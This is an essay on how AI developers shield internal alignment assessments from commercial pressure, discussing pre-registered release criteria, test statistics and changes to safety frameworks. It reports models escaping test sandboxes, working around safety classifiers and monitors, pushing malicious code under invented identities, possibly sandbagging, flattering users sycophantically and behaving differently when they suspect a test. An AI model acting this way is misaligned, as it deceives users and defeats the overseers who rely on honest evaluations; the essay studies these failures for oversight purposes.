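# Organizational safeguards that insulate internal alignment assessments from commercial pressure

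## What an alignment assessment is and how commercial pressure reaches it

An alignment assessment is a developer's judgment, based on tests and other evidence, of whether an AI model acts as its makers intend and stays within the authority they have given it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic carry one out before they release a new model. Evaluators, the people who design, run and interpret the assessment, mostly work for the company that made the model, and that company usually wants the model to pass. Commercial pressure is any push on evaluators' judgment from launch dates, revenue, rivals, investors or the company's wish to use the model in its own research. Developers have set up several internal safeguards to keep this pressure from changing the result.

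### From late training to launch

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful example because Anthropic published a long account of how it tested the model. In September 2026, the company released it as Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers and as Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both, engineers save copies of the model ("snapshots") at various points in training, and most of the published results come from the final one. Because the final snapshot exists only once training is over, the tests most relevant to the released model take place in the weeks when the rest of the company is waiting to ship it.

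Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests. For the alignment part, they searched the training data for signs that the model had learned to cheat its graders, ran an automated audit of its behaviour, analysed its internal workings, and read reports from colleagues who were already using it. Outside evaluators also tested various versions, and their findings informed the launch decision. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than one recent Claude model, Opus 5, but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. During internal use, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. One outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

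Anthropic then draws conclusions from all this in the system card and in a separate risk report, a written argument about how much severe risk its models pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. The alignment assessment is one of four supports for only one of those claims, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For an earlier pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), four people wrote the main text, two others reviewed it internally, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed it from outside.

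The recommendation and the decision come last. At OpenAI a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Some decisions now come before public launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning a test that the model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehaviour during the last, trial-and-error stage of training, and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

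### Why the result leaves room for judgment

A capability test usually has an answer key. In one Anthropic security benchmark, the model tries to find 1,829 software flaws that researchers have already published. Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor released in November 2026, found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The score is hard to dispute, although people can disagree about whether the benchmark matters.

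The same launch produced an alignment figure that looks just as exact. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This is clearly an improvement, but rerunning the test can't settle whether 3.1% is acceptable. That depends on how closely the artificial sandbox resembles real ones and on what else stands between the model and serious harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, drawing also on training monitoring, internal transcripts, outside tests and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic's assessments of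 borderline cases under its safety policy "a function of vibes", though he added that the decisions are good most of the time and tentatively agreed with this one.

Rare behaviour also takes many trials to detect. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of tasks, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, that means 30,000 trials, all representative of real use. Conversely, finding no failures in 1,800 scenarios would show only that the rate is probably below about one in 600. A widely used model performs far more tasks than any test suite contains, so a failure too rare for the tests to catch may still happen regularly after launch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so evaluators rely on proxies.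 To look for rare failures, OpenAI now gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to keep altering tasks until the model under test misbehaves.

Sometimes a failure is common in situations that the tests didn't cover. In June 2026 Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 as roughly comparable in its behaviour to Opus 4.8 and ahead of nearly all earlier Claude models. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but a human rejected the code. AISI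 said, fairly, that the set-up did not reflect commercial use. The June assessment had partly caught the tendency. It recorded that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake and that its internals showed it was aware of transgressing, but it still ranked the model favourably overall.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's measure is narrower. A judge model uses readings of the model's internals to score whether awareness of a test contributed to a concrete choice. Such awareness did so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*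 (2026), the forum writer cheema objected that the company offers little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the natural guess that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test kept some value for comparing them. Anthropic and AISI both investigated the July incident, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between them over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

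This lets an evaluator who wants a favourable result discount bad behaviour on the grounds that the model may have thought it was in a simulation. The same doubt should apply to good behaviour, but an evaluator with a launch date to meet has little reason to raise it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

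### How pressure gets in

Commercial pressure reaches assessments most visibly by shortening the time available for them. The best-documented case is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a July 2024 report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks to meet a date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, and invitations to a launch party went out before testing had begun.

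OpenAI disputed that. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He also said the team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because it made a bad result easier to report. But the team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results, so the reviewers were rushed as well as the testers.

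A second report came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter described cuts to resources as well as time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that new models sometimes got less than a week of testing, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous", suggested that talk of reduced testing was not very fair, and pointed to its newly updated safety framework. The number of days is a crude measure, because automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But time matters more for assessing alignment than capabilities. A benchmark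 can run overnight, but people have to work out why a model did something odd in one transcript out of thousands, and they cannot know beforehand how long that will take.

Both episodes show how commercial pressure works when nobody orders anyone to change a finding. They are past events and are not evidence of how OpenAI tests models now.

Commercial pressure can also reach an assessment less visibly, through its staff and computing power. A manager who cuts these resources reduces what the assessment can find without taking a view on any particular model. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites sources who said the company never delivered it. The team did long-term research and did not assess releases, so the case is only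 an analogy, but it is a closer one now that searching for rare failures takes so much computing power.

Commercial pressure can also influence the choice of tests and testers. Developers decide which scenarios to run, which snapshot to test, and which outsiders get access before launch. Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), although AISI did test Mythos 5.2 two months later. The decision was Anthropic's, though its motive may not have been commercial, since it had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident.

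The wording of an assessment is chosen near the end, and it is the part that readers of the published documents can most easily check. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "is better aligned than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, citing a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good evidence for the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the new rate is low enough. To OpenAI's credit, it also reported alongside this claim that Astra had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try. Words such as "rare" and "low severity" are also open to interpretation, so an author can use them to change a conclusion substantially while keeping every number correct.

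Finally, commercial pressure can reach evaluators through their equity and careers. Staff at AI companies commonly hold stock, so a delay that costs the company money may cost the evaluator money too. The colleagues whose launch is at stake may also later have a say in the evaluator's promotion. This pressure is hard to document from outside because it leaves no written record. The closest evidence is that the Post's sources on GPT-4o asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

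### Suppression and motivated reasoning

These routes can lead to deliberate suppression or to motivated reasoning. In deliberate suppression, someone knows of a bad result and hides it, softens it or pressures the person who found it. In motivated reasoning, people who want the launch reach the convenient answer and sincerely believe it. They accept a good result if the evidence allows it, but a bad one only if the evidence leaves them no choice.

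GPT-4o looks much more like the second. Nobody in the Post's account describes a concealed result. The employees who complained about the schedule had expected the model to pass, and a week can easily seem long enough for a test when everyone expects a pass. People close to the events then disagreed, apparently in good faith, about whether the process had failed.

The two failures call for different safeguards. An evaluator whom no product manager can punish is well placed to resist suppression, but she may still persuade herself that a model passes. Fixing the pass mark in advance makes that harder, but it does little good if an executive can suppress the result. Secrecy inside the company makes both failures harder to catch. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether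 it had kept those promises.

Five safeguards recur in what developers do or what critics ask of them:

- Release criteria written in advance state what a model must show before release, and evaluators lodge them with someone else before they know the results.
- Separate reporting lines keep evaluators' pay, promotion and job security out of the hands of the people responsible for the product.
- A safety advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release, and in the stronger versions it can stop one.
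- In a premortem, a team assumes that its assessment has turned out to be wrong and writes down why.
- An internal red team consists of staff whose job is to find what is wrong with the model or with the assessment of it.

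## Writing release criteria before the results are known

Pre-registering a release criterion means dating the text and giving it to someone else before anyone knows the results. This mainly guards against motivated reasoning. An evaluator who learns a week before launch that a model misbehaved in 2% of runs can easily find reasons why 2% is acceptable. That is much harder if she wrote "under 1%" a month earlier and a colleague has the dated text. She may have been wrong about 1%, but if she or her managers want a looser limit, they have to ask for it openly and give a reason.

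### What a usable criterion fixes

"The model must stay within its authority" is too vague for any model to fail. A usable criterion settles eight matters in advance:

- The behaviour, defined closely enough that two readers would sort the same transcripts in the same way. The definition alone can decide the result. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one medical trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, ran from 0.23 to 0.94.
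- The test set, including the exact instructions, the tools and any safeguards that are switched on. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.
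- The snapshot, and how long it may reason before acting. Otherwise evaluators can test several versions and report the best one.
- The number of runs, and how many different tasks they cover.
- The threshold, with the confidence that the evidence must reach.
- The treatment of ambiguous cases. OpenAI reports that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of runs of one test. Someone has to decide beforehand whether an arguable attempt counts.
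- The people who may amend the criterion, and until when.
- The place where the dated text is lodged. Its keeper should be outside both the evaluation team and the product team, and should hold on to every version.

A complete criterion might read as follows. Evaluators test the final snapshot on 300 tasks drawn at random from a pool the training team has never seen, using the model's highest reasoning setting and no external safeguards. The model passes if it takes no action that meets the attached definition of "unauthorised". Two reviewers judge each doubtful case without knowing which model produced it, and the case counts as a failure unless both clear it. Only the head of evaluation may change the criterion, and only before the first run. A board committee holds the dated copy.

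### How many runs, and how many tries

As noted earlier, catching a failure rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* runs (the rule of three), which gives 300 runs for a 1% limit. The chance that *n* independent runs show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs only about 5% of the time. If no run fails, the result therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%.

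Shorter tests often let bad models through. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, twice the limit. A test of 50 runs shows no failures with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the developer tests five equally bad snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵, or about 90%. The team can test every snapshot honestly and still publish a misleading report by describing only the one that passed. With 300 runs per snapshot, the same model passes a single test about 0.2% of the time, and at least one test in five about 1.2% of the time.

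These figures hold only if the results are independent. Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the real chance for five short tests is between 36% and 90%. Runs can also depend on each other, so an evaluator learns much less from thirty attempts at each of ten tasks than from one attempt at each of 300.

Testing several snapshots is reasonable because it shows developers how training is going. They can keep the final verdict sound by naming the deciding snapshot in advance. Alternatively, they can allow five tries and require about 460 clean runs in each, which limits to 5% the overall chance of wrongly passing a model whose failure rate is at the 1% limit.

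Under a rule of no failures in 300 runs, a good model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would also fail about a quarter of the time. Everyone involved would suspect bad luck, probably correctly, and would want to run the test again. It is better to plan for this by allowing up to two failures in about 630 runs. This criterion gives the same 95% assurance about the 1% limit, and the good model passes about 97% of the time. The extra runs use more computing power, but they make it harder to justify a rerun by blaming a failure on bad luck.

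The same arithmetic applies to published results. In the UK AISI exercise with the clearer instructions, Astra failed in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1.25%, so this result would not meet a criterion of "under 1% with 95% confidence".

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has tried pre-registration on a large scale. Since 2000, researchers have been able to register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US database, and name its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25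 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

The drop is large, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations and make no causal claim. Tougher comparisons don't account for the drop, since researchers tested against a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%). Better ordinary heart care might, because it leaves less for a new treatment to improve. The funding institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, but left most of the earlier ones to outside investigators. In addition, their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the register opened. Researchers must have registered those partway through, which is a weaker safeguard than registering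 before the start.

I find another of their numbers more useful.

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Nearly half of the research teams could therefore have presented a favourable result as their main finding if they had not already registered a different outcome. This evidence does not depend on comparing the two periods. It shows how often registration removed that option, but not how many teams would have used it.

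Comparisons between registered and unregistered trials of the same years point weakly in the same direction. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of the same treatment within 32 pooled analyses. Trials not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits. Their odds ratios, where lower means a larger benefit, were 0.81 times those of the other trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes no difference. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%), but *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no significant difference among 169 acupuncture trials. Careful researchers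 may also be more likely to register their trials, which would produce a gap even if registration itself had no effect.

There is much firmer evidence that people depart from what they registered. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies of such departures. In the median study, 31% of trials had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one. Where reviewers could tell whether a change favoured a statistically significant result, it often did.

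*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 292 trials at German university hospitals and found that researchers had changed a primary outcome at some point in 161 of them. Only 2 of the 161 publications mentioned the change. In 41 trials, the final register entry matched the publication, and the change was visible only in the register's older versions. Whoever keeps a release criterion therefore needs every version of it, not just the latest.

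Someone with the standing to object also has to compare the report with the criterion. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They found discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials, which breached a reporting standard that all five journals had publicly endorsed. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of these trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received.

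An AI developer has more room for choice than a medical researcher because it can rerun a test overnight and retrain the model between attempts. This strengthens the case for fixing criteria in advance, but it also means that filing them will achieve little unless someone outside the team compares them with the final report. Outsiders can seldom do this for alignment assessments because developers mostly keep their criteria private.

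### What developers fix in advance

Developers do publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, usually in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. The "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is partly numerical. A model reaches it if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024.

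Even a threshold written in words can constrain a company's release decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI published a definition that classed a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the company concluded that Astra met this definition, and that it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards.

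The 2025 framework treats alignment more loosely. It covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and the undermining of safeguards, but it lists both as "research categories", with suggested responses and no thresholds. This is defensible, because OpenAI reserves thresholds for risks that it can measure, and nobody had a reliable measure of either. But the lack of thresholds matters more now. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

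OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, goes a little further by setting three tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model at the second tier can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. Honest reviewers could disagree about whether that describes Astra, which can "sometimes" evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try.

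Under the same framework, OpenAI's staff set performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is defensible, since any single test can be faulty, but it leaves room for the motivated reasoning that a fixed criterion should prevent. OpenAI has limited this risk by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. This default is a good rule for ambiguous cases, and alignment criteria could include a similar one.

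OpenAI does have alignment criteria of some sort. It reports that after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 it strengthened its alignment "thresholds", and it now runs a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. It has not said what the thresholds are. In the Astra system card, the alignment results appear mainly as comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

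| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted, off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Draws a flag for severe misbehaviour in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

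This is an improvement, and a comparison has an advantage over a fixed limit because if the test is artificial, that affects both models. But being better than the last model is a weak condition for release when that model attacked off-limits systems in more than half of the hardest cases. The alignment section gives no rate at which OpenAI would have held Astra back, so a reader cannot tell whether 19% on the warnings test was a pass, a tolerated failure or irrelevant to the decision. OpenAI does note that the test mostly covers low-stakes situations and runs without the safeguards that would stop many of these actions in practice.

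OpenAI also writes in the card that it was confident in releasing Astra because the model respected restrictions more often, even though it had become harder to monitor. That may well be the right decision, but better alignment scores are weaker evidence if evaluators can see less of what the model is doing. OpenAI does not say how large a loss of visibility would have outweighed the better scores, a limit that a criterion could have set beforehand.

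### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already learned what can happen when a model's numbers are favourable and doubts about it have no formal weight. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. On 2 May the company published a fuller and unusually frank review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

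The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's answers are scored and it becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

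OpenAI ran its usual checks before launch, and its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

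None of these checks could have blocked the launch because of sycophancy. OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not turned that guidance into a release criterion.

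OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few testers had misgivings. It launched, citing the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call." The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

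OpenAI's review mentions no deadline or rival, so this was not a repeat of the rushed testing of the original GPT-4o a year earlier. If commercial pressure played a part, it probably influenced the choice of measure. The A/B test measured how much people liked the model in the first days, which is close to what a consumer company wants to know. The new reward signal had trained the model to maximise nearly the same thing, so the model would tend to win test users' approval, and the test was a poor independent check.

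A numerical criterion would not have helped, because nobody had a test for the behaviour that went wrong. Only the testers had noticed anything. Organizations therefore need to agree before launch, as with any other criterion, when qualitative evidence can block a release, because otherwise decision-makers will nearly always favour quantitative results over testers' impressions.

Such a rule can be simple. Testers write down their verdicts before they see any user figures. If two of, say, six independently report that something is wrong, or if one can point to transcripts that show it, the release waits until someone has investigated the concern with a targeted test or a named executive overrides the hold in writing. Testers only have to raise enough concern to trigger an investigation, not prove that the model is unsafe. In April 2025, that investigation might have taken a few days.

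The obvious drawback of letting testers trigger a hold is false alarms. Testers may feel that most new models are slightly off because they are used to the old one, and OpenAI's review does not include how often such doubts turned out to be unfounded. With a dated record of verdicts, the company would know this after a few releases and could then adjust the number of testers it takes to trigger a hold.

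### What became of the promise

In the same review, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measures or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. This was the right lesson, but the criterion was incomplete because OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who then decides.

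Sixteen months later, the Astra system card shows that part of the promise is in effect. OpenAI measures how often the model misreports its own work in coding tasks, where the previous model's rate was four times as high. It also tests whether the model reports that a search tool is broken, and how it handles long simulated conversations with users who are becoming emotionally dependent on it, a danger OpenAI raised after the 2025 update. Alignment results can also formally block internal use, which they could not do in 2025. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of disappointing alignment tests.

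The card offers less evidence for the qualitative half of the promise. Its alignment section contains no sycophancy test, no account of what hands-on testers thought of Astra, and no description of how their doubts could have stopped its release. OpenAI may have such a procedure internally. The published evidence suggests that the company now lets behaviour block a launch, but outsiders cannot check whether testers' feeling that something is "off" would be more likely to stop one than it was in 2025.

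### Training to the test

The best argument against fixed criteria is that people will train to them, whereas nobody can optimise for loose judgment. Once a team knows that the model must score under 1% on a particular test, it can adjust the training until the model does, and the score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A developer might do this in good faith, by fixing each failure as it turns up.

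Leaving release criteria vague gives less protection against training to the test than it seems to. OpenAI had no fixed criterion for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, yet it still trained the model on something very close to the measure it then used to judge the launch. The vagueness also made the problem harder to notice.

A better answer is to publish the criterion but withhold the test questions. Evaluators can fix and announce the behaviour, the threshold, the number of runs and the method of building the tasks, while keeping the tasks from the training team. If engineers then train the model to respect limits in general, they are doing what the criterion is meant to encourage. OpenAI already does some of this. It built two of the tests in the table, on refusals and on warnings, after Astra's training had finished. When Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting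 known software flaws, staff worried that the material had been in its training data, so they built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

Hidden tasks, however, become less reliable as tests once engineers study a snapshot's failures on them to fix the model. The tasks then influence training even if nobody trains the model on them directly, so the next snapshot needs new ones. A criterion should therefore set aside a reserve of unused tasks and limit how often the team may draw on it, which also limits the number of attempts to pass.

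It helps if someone outside the developer writes some of the tasks. Astra never attacked the planted system in OpenAI's own hacking test, but that perfect score did not carry over to UK AISI's similar exercises. There, Astra misbehaved in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. The comparison is imperfect because Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and AISI is still working out how much that affected the model's behaviour.

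Keeping a test secret does not prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test it has never seen. OpenAI suggests treating results that show reasoning about being tested much like results on questions the model saw in training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting expressed awareness of being tested. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way. A release criterion can state in advance how much test awareness makes a result void, so that evaluators do not have to decide this when they already know whether the model passed.

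## Changing the criteria after they are set

Release criteria sometimes have to change. Tests wear out as models improve, definitions turn out to have gaps, and a costly safeguard may prove to guard against the wrong danger. A change is a correction if it makes the criterion a better measure of the risk its authors had in mind. It is a retreat if it mainly spares the company from failing. Motivated reasoning can make a retreat look like a correction, so the circumstances of a change are a better guide than the stated reasons. Four questions are worth asking:

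- How close was a launch? A flaw that someone reports the week before a release may be real, but that is also when the company most wants to find one.
- Who asked for the change? A request from evaluators who found a broken test deserves more trust than one from the people whose model is about to take it.
- Did the company publish the old and new texts side by side? Without a marked-up comparison, known as a redline, readers can easily miss a changed footnote.
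- Would the model awaiting release have failed the old text? The company can usually answer this in a sentence, so silence counts against it.

No single fact settles whether a change to the criteria was justified. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, it recorded there that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. Anthropic had missed the original deadline, but it disclosed this itself. Its reason for the extension, that a short interval leads to rushed tests, would have been a good one even if it had finished on time.

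### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer releases a high-risk system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

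OpenAI released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day, but neither needed the clause because OpenAI judged that neither had reached the "High" level in any category. Writing an exception down in advance is also better than improvising one under pressure, and OpenAI has to tell the public if it uses the clause.

The conditions are weak, however. OpenAI decides whether they hold, and it could be "more protective" than a rival with almost no safeguards while having very few itself. The clause could also lead to a series of cuts across companies. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, and a second cuts its own to slightly more than none. A third can then cite both to justify cutting its own. Each can argue that its decision adds little risk, though the decisions together may add a lot. A rival's launch is already one of the main sources of commercial pressure,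 and this clause makes it a formal reason to require fewer safeguards.

### Anthropic's footnote of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, changed a single footnote. The policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Some of these safeguards protect against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before the change, the only employees the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

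Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days later, on 22 May. Its earlier models had needed only the lower standard, so the company narrowed this requirement just before first having to meet it.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly change the risk. Models that automate AI research are dangerous mostly because they could sabotage the company from inside, which does not depend on theft.

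These arguments are sensible, but Anthropic could have made them on 31 March, when it published version 2.1, rather than in May. Perhaps staff noticed the problem only when they prepared to apply the standard, which is a common way to find flaws in a rule. Anthropic published a redline and described the change accurately in its log, though it called the revision "minor". It did not state in either the log or the changelog whether the security around Opus 4 would have met the old footnote. Without that information, the change looks like a retreat, even if the new text is better.

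### Giving up the promise to pause

The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the company's public commitment, in place since 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment meant the company would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

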